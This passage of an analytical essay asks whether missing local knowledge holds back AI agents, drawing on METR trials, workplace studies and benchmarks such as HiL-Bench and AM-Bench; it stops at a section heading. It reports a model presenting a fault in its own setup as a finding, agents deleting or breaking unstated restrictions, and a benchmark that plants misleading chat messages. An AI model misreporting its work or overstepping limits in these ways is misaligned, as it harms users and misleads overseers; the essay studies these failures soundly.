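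Replacement is slow. In 2019, GAO listed ten similar systems that together cost about $337 million a year to run. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them. Walsh attributed the delays to the systems' size and importance and to shortages of money and expertise. Poor planning is another likely cause. Only three of the 11 systems on GAO's newer list had plans with all the elements it looks for: dates, a description of the work and what will happen to the old system. Graham's *VA's benefits system overhaul is running into some familiar problems* (August 2026) describes an audit that found gaps in planning, cost estimates and oversight at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

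Agencies have particular trouble planning how to switch old systems off. According to TechRadar's *The IRS has loads of legacy IT*, an audit found that the US tax agency had 107 old systems due for retirement but decommissioning plans for only two. Before an agency can retire a system, it has to find out who still depends on it.

Agencies also lose the reasons for recent decisions. GAO tells other agencies to document their plans, and presumably knew to document its own. But its inspector general found that it had changed a five-year plan for modernizing its systems into open-ended work without clearly documenting the change, as FedScoop's *OIG dings GAO over documentation of evolving IT modernization strategy* (2026) reports.

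A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, H.R. 8408, would require agencies to list every old system they use and write five-year plans for them, according to CGI, a technology contractor. The list would be useful, but it would not record why each system works as it does.

### What a program does and why

AI has made it much easier to find out what a program does. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explains that games suit AI agents because software can automatically check the rebuilt version against the original.

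This is impressive, and more than most companies need, since they usually have at least some of their source code. It also removes a difficulty that Microsoft's developers reported to LaToza and colleagues in 2006, when 69 percent said it took a lot of effort to understand how code works. But 82 percent said the same about understanding why somebody had written it that way, and even a perfect reconstruction of the code doesn't include those reasons.

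This is also easier with games than with business software. Nearly everything that matters about a game happens inside it, and the hobbyists know what it is for because they have played it. A pension program depends on laws, banks, employers and habits that appear nowhere in its code. An agent could translate such a program from COBOL into a modern language, reproduce its behavior exactly, and still miss at least three kinds of reasons behind the code.

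**Outside agreements.** The program waits until ten past six each morning to send out payments because a bank asked for the delay in 1998. The only record of the request was a letter that someone has since thrown away. The agent can see the delay, but might reasonably guess that an earlier job needs time to finish.

One branch of the code handles claims from people who once worked for a county agency that no longer exists. An agent can find the branch by reading the code, but the branch may look unused in the logs. If such claims arrive at random about once a year, there is about a 61 percent chance that six months of logs will contain none, and about a 14 percent chance that two years of logs will contain none. Other paths may run only at year-end or after a change in the law, so the agent would need to know when they run as well as how often.

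People may rely on an error in old software. Suppose a program calculates daily interest as though every year had 366 days. A contractor noticed long ago that the figures were slightly low and has multiplied them by 366/365 ever since. If an AI agent corrects the error, the contractor's figures will become about 0.27 percent too high. Comparing the new program with the old one would show that the agent had changed something, but not that anyone depended on the error.

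The safest course is to copy everything, including the errors. This may be good enough for many projects, which is a serious argument against the idea that old systems stay in place because the reasons behind them are lost. With a faithful copy, an agency could stop relying on unsupported hardware and a language that few people know, without finding out why the payments wait until ten past six. It could run both versions side by side for a while and investigate only the differences.

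Even copying the logic exactly doesn't guarantee the same results. IBM mainframes normally sort letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits before letters. If another office's program expects the records in a certain order, it could fail after the translation even if every calculation is right. *COBOL still runs critical business systems because replacing the system is harder* (Nordqvist, 2026) makes a similar point about the business rules and data links that have built up around COBOL programs over decades.

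The agency would also end up with a modern program that nobody understands any better than the old one. The missing reasons would matter again at the first request for a change, which is when Naur said a program's death becomes visible. More people could read the code, and an agent could quickly list every part of it that a change might affect, but someone would still have to find out whether the bank minds receiving the payments at five.

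A very large test of AI-assisted translation may come from the US Social Security Administration. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025) reported that the agency planned to use AI to help upgrade its COBOL systems. One unnamed source expected this to take three years and cost about $1 billion, but that forecast is not evidence of how well the method works. A fair evaluation should cover at least one full year of operation, so that the annual jobs run. It should also count complaints from the banks, employers and other agencies that receive the system's output, because they may be the only ones who know what the old program did for them.

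## Whether missing local knowledge holds agents back

Workers who lack local knowledge are slower, and they sometimes break things that nobody told them about. AI agents probably have the same problems, but the size of the effect has to be measured. Since 2025, several organizations have tested AI tools and agents on real or realistic work. These tests are better at showing that an agent did badly than at showing why, because an agent that never learned a fact can produce the same bad work as one that read the fact and ignored it.

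### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large public software projects. Each developer listed real tasks in a project they already worked on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

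These developers had plenty of local knowledge. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Becker and colleagues calculated the change in time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

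adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. The result was 0.19, so a job that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes when the developer could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the trial, they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

Because chance decided which tasks allowed AI, the trial is good evidence that the tools caused the slowdown. It is much weaker evidence about the reason. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found some support for five:

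- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew the projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unstated knowledge of the project.

The last explanation concerns tacit knowledge and depends on developers' reports. One said that AI behaved like a new contributor and picked the wrong place to make edits. Another said that the model didn't know the data the code would encounter, or that one line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility." This developer found it very hard to give the model such knowledge. This describes the problem well, but nobody measured how much time developers lost to it. Becker and colleagues also say that they often asked probing questions, which may have influenced the answers.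 These developers were also wrong about whether AI had made them faster, though they may still have been right about the misplaced edits, which are easier to notice than a few lost minutes.

For roughly the second half of the tasks, developers rated their experience with that type of task beforehand, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well. The AI may have lacked knowledge that the developers had, or they may already have been so fast that it had little time to save. Suppose that prompting an AI tool and correcting its work takes 70 minutes for anyone. A newcomer who would need two hours alone saves 50 minutes, while an expert who would need one hour loses ten, even though the tool's work is equally good in both cases. Both explanations involve local knowledge, but the AI's work is worse for lacking it only in the first.

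But the trial also included a case in which the tool filled a gap in a developer's local knowledge. The developer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and it found a helper function that the developer hadn't known existed. Even after five years on a project, a person can be unaware of code that a tool can find by searching.

### The second trial

AI tools improved quickly, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), point toward a speedup.

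| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any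 one task had taken.

Some of the returning developers had presumably complained in early 2025 that AI didn't know their projects. If AI really went from slowing their tasks by 19 percent to speeding them up by 18 percent, better models are a more likely explanation than developers writing down five years of project history. But the tools may also have had more local knowledge than before, because newer tools can search a project more thoroughly and a few developers may have started keeping notes for their agents.

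The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, which should have less unwritten history. If that history were the main obstacle, AI should have helped them more than it helped the returning developers. AI seems to have helped them less, but the intervals for the two groups overlap so much that this is only weak evidence.

### Code that passes its tests

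In both trials, a person could correct the AI before anyone else saw its work. METR has also studied code changes that agents wrote for SWE-bench, the public software problems that Kwa and colleagues used. An agent passes if its change satisfies automated tests. But human maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research. Their reasons were poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions.

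Unlike code quality, which is mostly a general skill, conventions are local, but many are written down. Becker and colleagues mention early tests in which agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on some of the projects in their trial. The agents often got the core of a change right but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. Many projects check style rules automatically, so an agent that breaks them has failed to run the check or ignored the result, rather than lacked the knowledge. Other conventions are known only to reviewers, such as a preference for three plain lines of code over one clever one. A count of rejections for "convention violations" mixes violations of written and unwritten conventions.

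The rejection rate of one half should also be compared with the rate for people. If the same maintainers would reject a third of the changes that skilled first-time contributors send them, only the difference, a sixth of the changes, would reflect anything specific to AI. Human contributors also usually get comments and a second try after a rejection. A company deciding how to supervise an agent would benefit from knowing how many of the rejected changes the agent could have fixed after one comment.

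### What time horizons leave out

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, so the time horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the agent works. METR times people on each task, tests the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

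Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

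METR's time horizons measure what agents can do when local knowledge hardly matters. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both the agents and the people. The people who set the times are skilled, but they come to each task with little or no background. So a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. METR warns against concluding from a three-day time horizon that an agent can take over any three-day job with even odds of success.

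Converting a time horizon into an experienced employee's hours depends on how much longer newcomers take. If they take 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers suggested, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an employee between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. If newcomers instead lose a fixed 80 minutes per job, the same task would take an employee more than 25 hours.

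Suppose the less favorable reading is right, and lacking local knowledge makes every job as hard for an agent as one *k* times longer. The growth in time horizons would make up for this after

3.6 × log₂ *k* months,

which is about 8 months for *k* = 5 and 15 months for *k* = 18. On this view, missing local knowledge delays autonomy by about a year and does not limit it for long.

But the calculation assumes that a more capable agent can always compensate for what it doesn't know. That is plausible when the knowledge is in the code but hard to find. It is wrong for the billing job if the records hold no trace of the accountants' habit, because the agent couldn't discover it by searching. The delay is therefore a reasonable estimate only for knowledge that has left traces.

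Consistent failure on a task doesn't show that an agent is missing knowledge. Another attempt won't supply an absent fact, but an agent can also fail every time because it lacks skill. In METR's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks contain the information needed to solve them, so the repeated failures must have come mostly from lack of skill.

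The exact figures are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

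METR's November update also included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A human outsider might also struggle with this task, because an evaluation's usefulness depends partly on what METR needs and already has. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task seems to require no local knowledge, so the models' judgment was probably at fault. If so, they presumably have the same weakness when they work inside organizations.

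### Agents in real workplaces

Evidence from workplaces is more direct but harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported several weaknesses, including poor understanding of the organization's priorities. METR had criticized the method of Anthropic's previous survey. Even a perfect survey of 18 people would show only which weaknesses they had noticed, not how much each one affected the work. The reported trouble with priorities is also ambiguous. Perhaps nobody had told the model which project mattered most that month, or perhaps somebody had and it worked on something else.

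Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more work, about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts, listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as done, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

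One would expect this division of labor if people hold the local knowledge and agents don't, but also if people simply like to choose their own goals. A customer who hires a decorator makes most of the planning decisions, even if the decorator has better taste. The study also left out sessions with no person taking part, where agents plan the most.

The same study rated how much expertise each user showed at the task.

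| | Novice users | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Session succeeded, with verifiable evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| Session at least partly succeeded | 77% | 91–92% |
| Session ran into trouble and the user gave up without any code | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts also got more work out of each instruction, with a typical prompt leading to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. So a person's knowledge does seem to help the agent through ordinary instructions. But the study's expertise ratings don't separate local knowledge from general professional knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who knows exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and spots a mistake it makes at month-end. Some of those rules come from her training and would be the same at any company, while others may be specific to her employer.

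The model also inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse, but anyone may look less expert in a session that is going badly. Anthropic compared similar kinds of tasks, but that doesn't remove this problem.

The study's definition of success matters even more for the argument about autonomy. Evidence of success included passing tests, saved code and thanks from the user. The billing cleanup would probably have counted as a success, because the transcript would have ended weeks before the accountants opened their file. The argument's fourth premise is about mistakes that nobody in the session notices, and a study of this kind can't count them.

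Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work and had people grade the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt and Epoch had started using the model for it.

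The reported failures have little to do with knowledge of Epoch. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher who knew nothing about Epoch would have suspected the setup. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received local knowledge, at least in the form of many examples of Epoch's style, but failed to learn from it and produced a cluttered graph.

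Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Neither had prior experience of working at Epoch, so a difference in prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. Fable may have been better at finding information in the materials, or better at the work itself. Hong describes models that reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

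Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. Local knowledge could explain the remaining gap between a contractor and an employee. But as with METR's contractors, Epoch's employees may also be better analysts than its contractors.

The AA-Briefcase benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives agents the kind of archive a new employee might inherit. Its projects would last several weeks and come with thousands of files, including Slack threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

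So access to the files was not enough, which counts against the simplest version of the weak claim. However, the 3 percent sounds worse than it is. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model had an 84 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 3 percent of the time. A company would regard such work as a decent draft that needed checking. The test also can't measure the effect of knowledge that people never wrote down, because fair grading requires everything an agent needs to be in the files.

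The most favorable evidence from a workplace comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably contributed most of the increase. Any gaps in the agents' knowledge of Anthropic have evidently not stopped them from being very useful there. But they work among some of the people best able to direct them, and their usefulness under direction doesn't show that they can safely be left to work alone. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

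### Telling the causes apart

Most of these studies report bad work without isolating its cause. Causes could include the agent lacking a fact, weighing the facts badly, not checking its work, or having unclear instructions. If a skilled outsider with the same materials would have made the same mistake, the agent probably lacked knowledge or a clear instruction. Otherwise, more local knowledge might not have helped.

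| What happened | Would a skilled outsider have done the same? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool didn't know that a line had to stay for backwards compatibility | Probably | Missing knowledge |
| Agents broke style rules that software could have checked | No | Poor checking |
| GPT-6 Astra reported a fault in its own setup as a finding | No | Poor checking |
| Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graph despite examples of the house style | Probably not | Weak judgment |
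| Models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless | Hard to say | Weak judgment or missing knowledge |
| Coding sessions with novice users failed more often | Often | Unclear instructions |

The answers in the middle column are guesses, because nobody gave these tasks to outsiders under the same conditions. For the graph, it would be surprising if a good professional designer had done as badly, since designers regularly pick up a client's style from examples. A defender of the strong claim could reply that examples can't fully convey the Epoch staff's sense of what makes a good Epoch graphic, which is possible.

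Unclear instructions are the hardest cause to separate from missing knowledge, because an instruction that is clear to a colleague can be useless to a newcomer. The engineer who asked for unused jobs to be deleted thought her request was clear. One test is to give the instruction to an experienced colleague. If the colleague also has to ask what it means, the instruction was unclear. If the colleague understands it immediately, it relied on local knowledge that the agent didn't have.

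The causes of failure also interact. An agent that checked its work more carefully might notice that it was missing something, and one with better judgment might ask before deleting a file. General improvements in models can therefore reduce the damage from missing knowledge without supplying it. This makes it difficult to infer anything about local knowledge from a rise in scores, or to attribute a low score to its absence.

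### An experiment that would isolate it

To measure the effect of missing local knowledge, researchers would have to vary the knowledge and keep the agent and the tasks the same. METR's trials varied whether people could use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a recent METR pilot that varied the model instead. Participants all had the same job, speeding up a script that trains a model, and were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot shows that a fixed task can produce a clear comparison, and researchers could use the same approach with one model and two sets of notes that differ in local knowledge.

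They would start by drawing tasks at random from a company's real backlog, since staff who choose the tasks might pick ones that suit their argument. The agent would then attempt each task under three conditions:

1. It gets the request as somebody wrote it, plus the company's ordinary records.
2. It also gets a clearer version of the request, which an outside editor has written using only those records.
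3. It also gets the relevant facts that an experienced employee would have known, but not the solution.

Agents are much better subjects than people for testing this, because the same agent can attempt a task under every condition with no memory of its other attempts. A person who has learned that the accounts team opens the file can't unlearn it before the next attempt.

Two groups of people would provide the comparison. Skilled newcomers would get the same materials as the agent in the third condition, and experienced employees would do a similar set of tasks as usual. Other employees would then grade all the work without knowing who or what had produced it. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

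| Who did the work | Acceptable work | Increase | What the increase would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the original request | 50% | | |
| Agent with a clearer request | 58% | 8 points | Unclear instructions |
| Agent with the missing facts as well | 72% | 14 points | Missing knowledge that someone could write down |
| Skilled newcomers with the same materials | 85% | 13 points | The agent's weaker judgment and checking |
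| Experienced employees | 90% | 5 points | Whatever the notes could not supply |

In this example, knowledge that someone could write down would explain 14 of the 40 points between the agent and the experienced employees. The strong claim could explain at most the last 5 points, and some of those might come from the employees being better at the job. If the newcomers had also got stuck at 72 percent, like the agent, the strong claim would be much more plausible.

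The experiment would be fairly modest in size. About 180 tasks per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 58 to 72 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same tasks in every condition should reduce that number. METR's maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes per solution. At that rate, grading 540 attempts by the agent would take about 32 hours, though longer tasks would take much longer to grade.

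The third condition would be the hardest to run fairly. An employee who sees the task first will write down exactly the fact that matters, which nobody could have done in advance for every possible task. Her notes would show how much the missing knowledge lowers the agent's performance, but not how much of that loss documentation could recover. To measure that, other employees would have to write general notes before anyone selected the tasks. Experiments with context files, the notes that coding agents read before working on a project, come close to this design.

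Graders would also need to check the work again later, because grading everything within a week would miss the mistakes that take longest to appear and underestimate the value of the facts in the third condition. For tasks like the billing cleanup, the researchers should restore anything the agent deleted and record who looks for it over the following year.

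## Whether agents can learn it from records, observation and questions

The argument's third premise is that agents can't pick up local knowledge as experienced employees did, because they lack contact with the people who hold it or can't make use of that contact. In a 2025 comment on METR's time-horizon study, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie argued almost the reverse, that agents could onboard better than any new hire once companies let them see what new hires see.

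### Albanie's argument

Albanie first estimates how much onboarding helps people. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and he uses a tenfold gap as a rule of thumb for how much familiarity speeds up work. The studies of newcomers, surgeons and analysts support the claim that familiarity is valuable, but not the tenfold figure, which comes from four short jobs. If unfamiliarity instead adds a fixed 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer 20 hours would take a newcomer only about 7 percent longer.

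He then claims that models take in material far faster than people do, but that nobody gives them what staff get. The material he lists as missing includes chat threads, plans and priorities, emails, transcripts of in-person conversations, and records of earlier work on the same server. He calls this a "context overhang" and blames it on formats designed for people and on security worries. He expected companies to overcome both because the material is so useful. That seems to be happening, since agents in several 2026 tests routinely search company chat, support tickets and customer records.

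Albanie's argument depends most on his third claim, that agents with this material will gain at least most of what people gain from onboarding. He imagines an agent that knows 100 code repositories, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads intimately, as no employee could. In the AA-Briefcase test, however, even the best model rarely met every requirement when it had thousands of project files to search. The test did not include a run without the files, so the files may still have helped a great deal.

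Albanie also claims that many long and valuable jobs depend on local knowledge. This is plausible, though he supports it only with a remark by METR's researchers that most engineering work refers to earlier context that is hard to describe briefly.

Albanie concluded that METR's trend, which comes from self-contained tasks, was too conservative, and he predicted a sharp rise in time horizons. The prediction market he set up on the next doubling resolved to "yes" after METR tested OpenAI's model o3, and horizons have kept growing quickly since. He was right about the speed, but the measurements don't test his reason for it, because METR's time-horizon tasks are still self-contained and agents can't have improved on them by reading a company's emails.

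### Searching the archive

An agent searches an archive by querying the company's chat, ticket and document systems, reading the results, and refining its queries. Archives are usually far larger than a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, so the agent sees only what its queries return and has to guess the words people used. For example, an accountant's message that "the balances are in" names neither the billing job nor its output file, so a search for either could miss it.

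*Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on what it calls hidden knowledge in the records of computer-generated companies. On one question, an agent that reads only the customer database wrongly answers that the cause was timing. The test paired six models with two agent programs each, and the best of the 12 combinations answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs. Agents had the most trouble picking the right record from several that looked alike. The result is good, but it provides little evidence about knowledge that has left no traces, because each question needs an exact answer that the testers can compute from the company's data.

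Chat messages can also mislead agents. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks about a support ticket and tells the agent to check two Slack channels first. The testers had planted messages in both channels saying the ticket had been reopened. Sixteen of 19 models relied on the messages and reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs overall. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and in one run it noted that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

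An agent will fail some of these tests if it trusts the official record over all other sources, and others if it trusts chat. A long-serving employee usually knows which of her company's systems people keep up to date, but an agent can't easily find this local knowledge by searching, because the contents of every system are presented as true. Claude Opus 5.5 managed without this knowledge by comparing the sources and reporting the conflict.

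Some knowledge is present in an archive but not in any single message. *SlackBench* (2026) tests for this with questions such as who on a project is not pulling their weight. It makes one team member, Bob, the free-rider by giving his results to other people, having him post vague, non-committal messages, and removing him from most of the serious discussions. Colleagues would notice this within weeks, but probably none of them would write it down. The benchmark also includes questions that the archive can't answer, because an agent that always gives an answer, even when it has found nothing, is dangerous in a different way.

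### Cases, observation and experience

Past decisions may show where a written rule stops applying. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* suggests comparing a case where a rule worked with one where it failed, and looking for the smallest difference that explains why, ideally a single variable. Suppose support staff sympathize with upset customers before discussing a solution. This calms one customer but annoys another, who only wanted to know the size of her refund. The variable is what the customer needs. An agent would still have to find out what the next customer needs, but it would know what to look up or ask, and when to hand the case to a person. The proposal is conceptual, but Cho and colleagues found that models can extract useful tacit knowledge from experts' behavior, which suggests that agents could do some of the comparing.

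Learning from records only works if the records contain failures. If one in a hundred apparently unused jobs has a hidden user, a record of 40 past deletions has about a 67 percent chance of including no such job. An agent would need records of about 300 deletions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and someone would need to have recorded what went wrong.

Watching experts at work could reveal habits they don't know they have. A company could give an agent screen recordings or, more cheaply, let it compare its own drafts with the versions people finally sent. But the more reliable an expert is, the less her behavior shows which of her habits matter. An agent that watched the clerk for a month would learn that she always runs her data export before lunch, but not why, because she never runs it late and so the agent never sees what happens at one o'clock.

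*Hivemind* proposes a system that would capture what people reveal as they work with AI assistants. In its main example, Bob solves an authentication problem with his assistant's help, and the assistant stores his reasoning. Three months later Alice has the same problem, and her assistant gets it from Bob's assistant without interrupting him. *Hivemind* describes what the assistants store as residues of tacit knowledge and says they cannot capture collective knowledge. The system exists as a prototype, and the paper leaves measuring its benefit to a company for later work.

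An agent can also keep its own memory by writing notes after each task and reading or searching them before the next. It would then not have to relearn the same repository for every job. But the notes are only as accurate as the agent's information about how its work turned out. After the billing cleanup, the agent would have recorded a success and perhaps noted that jobs are safe to delete if no program reads their output, making a similar mistake more likely.

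Further training changes the model itself by adjusting the numerical weights that determine its behavior. A company can train a model on its documents, or let it attempt tasks and reward good results. This could improve the model's habits as well as teach it facts. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) rewarded a fairly small model for asking useful questions. It became better at asking and at completing tasks, and the gains carried over between database work and software engineering.

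Training is a poor way to teach a model one fact about one file. The fact may appear once in millions of documents, and the company would have to train the model again when the accounts team changed its routine. Training also makes access harder to control. An administrator can restrict a document to the finance department, but can't easily stop a model trained on it from repeating its contents to somebody in sales. Albanie also expected this kind of training to come later, once it was worth the cost.

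### Asking people

Asking questions avoids many of these difficulties, because a person can supply facts that no record contains. But the agent has to notice that something is missing, and models have often been bad at this. For *HiL-Bench*, Trinh and colleagues took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the missing or muddled information.

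The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

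The agents were better at finding gaps than the collapse in their scores suggests, because they had to resolve every gap to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. If a task had four gaps and the model had an independent 61 percent chance of finding each, it would find all four on 14 percent of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36 percent of the time. Its score of 39 percent is about what one would expect from an agent that notices most gaps but seldom all of them. The simulated colleague was also less helpful than many real ones, who might volunteer a fact that the agent hadn't asked for.

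An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions:

*score* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the agent's questions that were about a real gap, and *R* is the share of gaps it asked about. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores 14.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the database tasks, with 57.5 percent.

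The timing of questions also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Most gaps became apparent only after it started work, so a company that makes its agents ask everything at the beginning would lose most of the useful questions.

Those results date from April 2026, and newer models seem much better. Scale Labs lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32 on the benchmark's leaderboard. Both scores are higher than any model's April score for completing the incomplete tasks or for asking good questions, though they may not be directly comparable.

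*HiL-Bench* is easier than the billing job in one respect, because the agent comes across the gaps as it works. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the billing job, because it sometimes left out a rule that the agent would not come across on its own. The researchers adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, by removing the goal, the necessary background or the restrictions on what the agent could do. They tested five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the text it sees. Each percentage below comes from 2,880 runs.

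| Missing from the task | Finished | Obeyed the restrictions | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Background | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents often stopped or asked when the goal was missing, but when a restriction was missing, they finished the task as often as usual and broke the restriction almost every time. The engineer in the billing case also left out a restriction, that the agent must not delete anything the accounts team uses.

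A success rate of zero suggests that the tasks gave an uninformed agent almost no chance of obeying by luck, so this is probably a worst case. A skilled outsider who hadn't heard of the restriction might have broken it too. How rarely the agents asked questions is more worrying. For the final column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average on the complete task. The result improved by only 3.2 points, which implies that agents asked in roughly 4 percent of these runs. Across all the incomplete tasks, agents asked in an average of 26.6 percent of runs with one harness and about 10 percent with the others, so a company may get more questions by changing the software around a model.

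More questions would also take more of people's time. If 50 agents each ask four questions a day and each answer takes five minutes, answering them takes nearly 17 hours, or about two people's working days. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats this as a problem of sharing limited attention. While an agent waits for an answer, it can often do the parts of its task that don't depend on that answer. Having more of this work can make asking sooner worthwhile, which increases the demand on the person answering. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that the user may not know the answer. The engineer who ordered the billing cleanup didn't, so the agent would also have had to work out whom to ask.

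### Collins on machines

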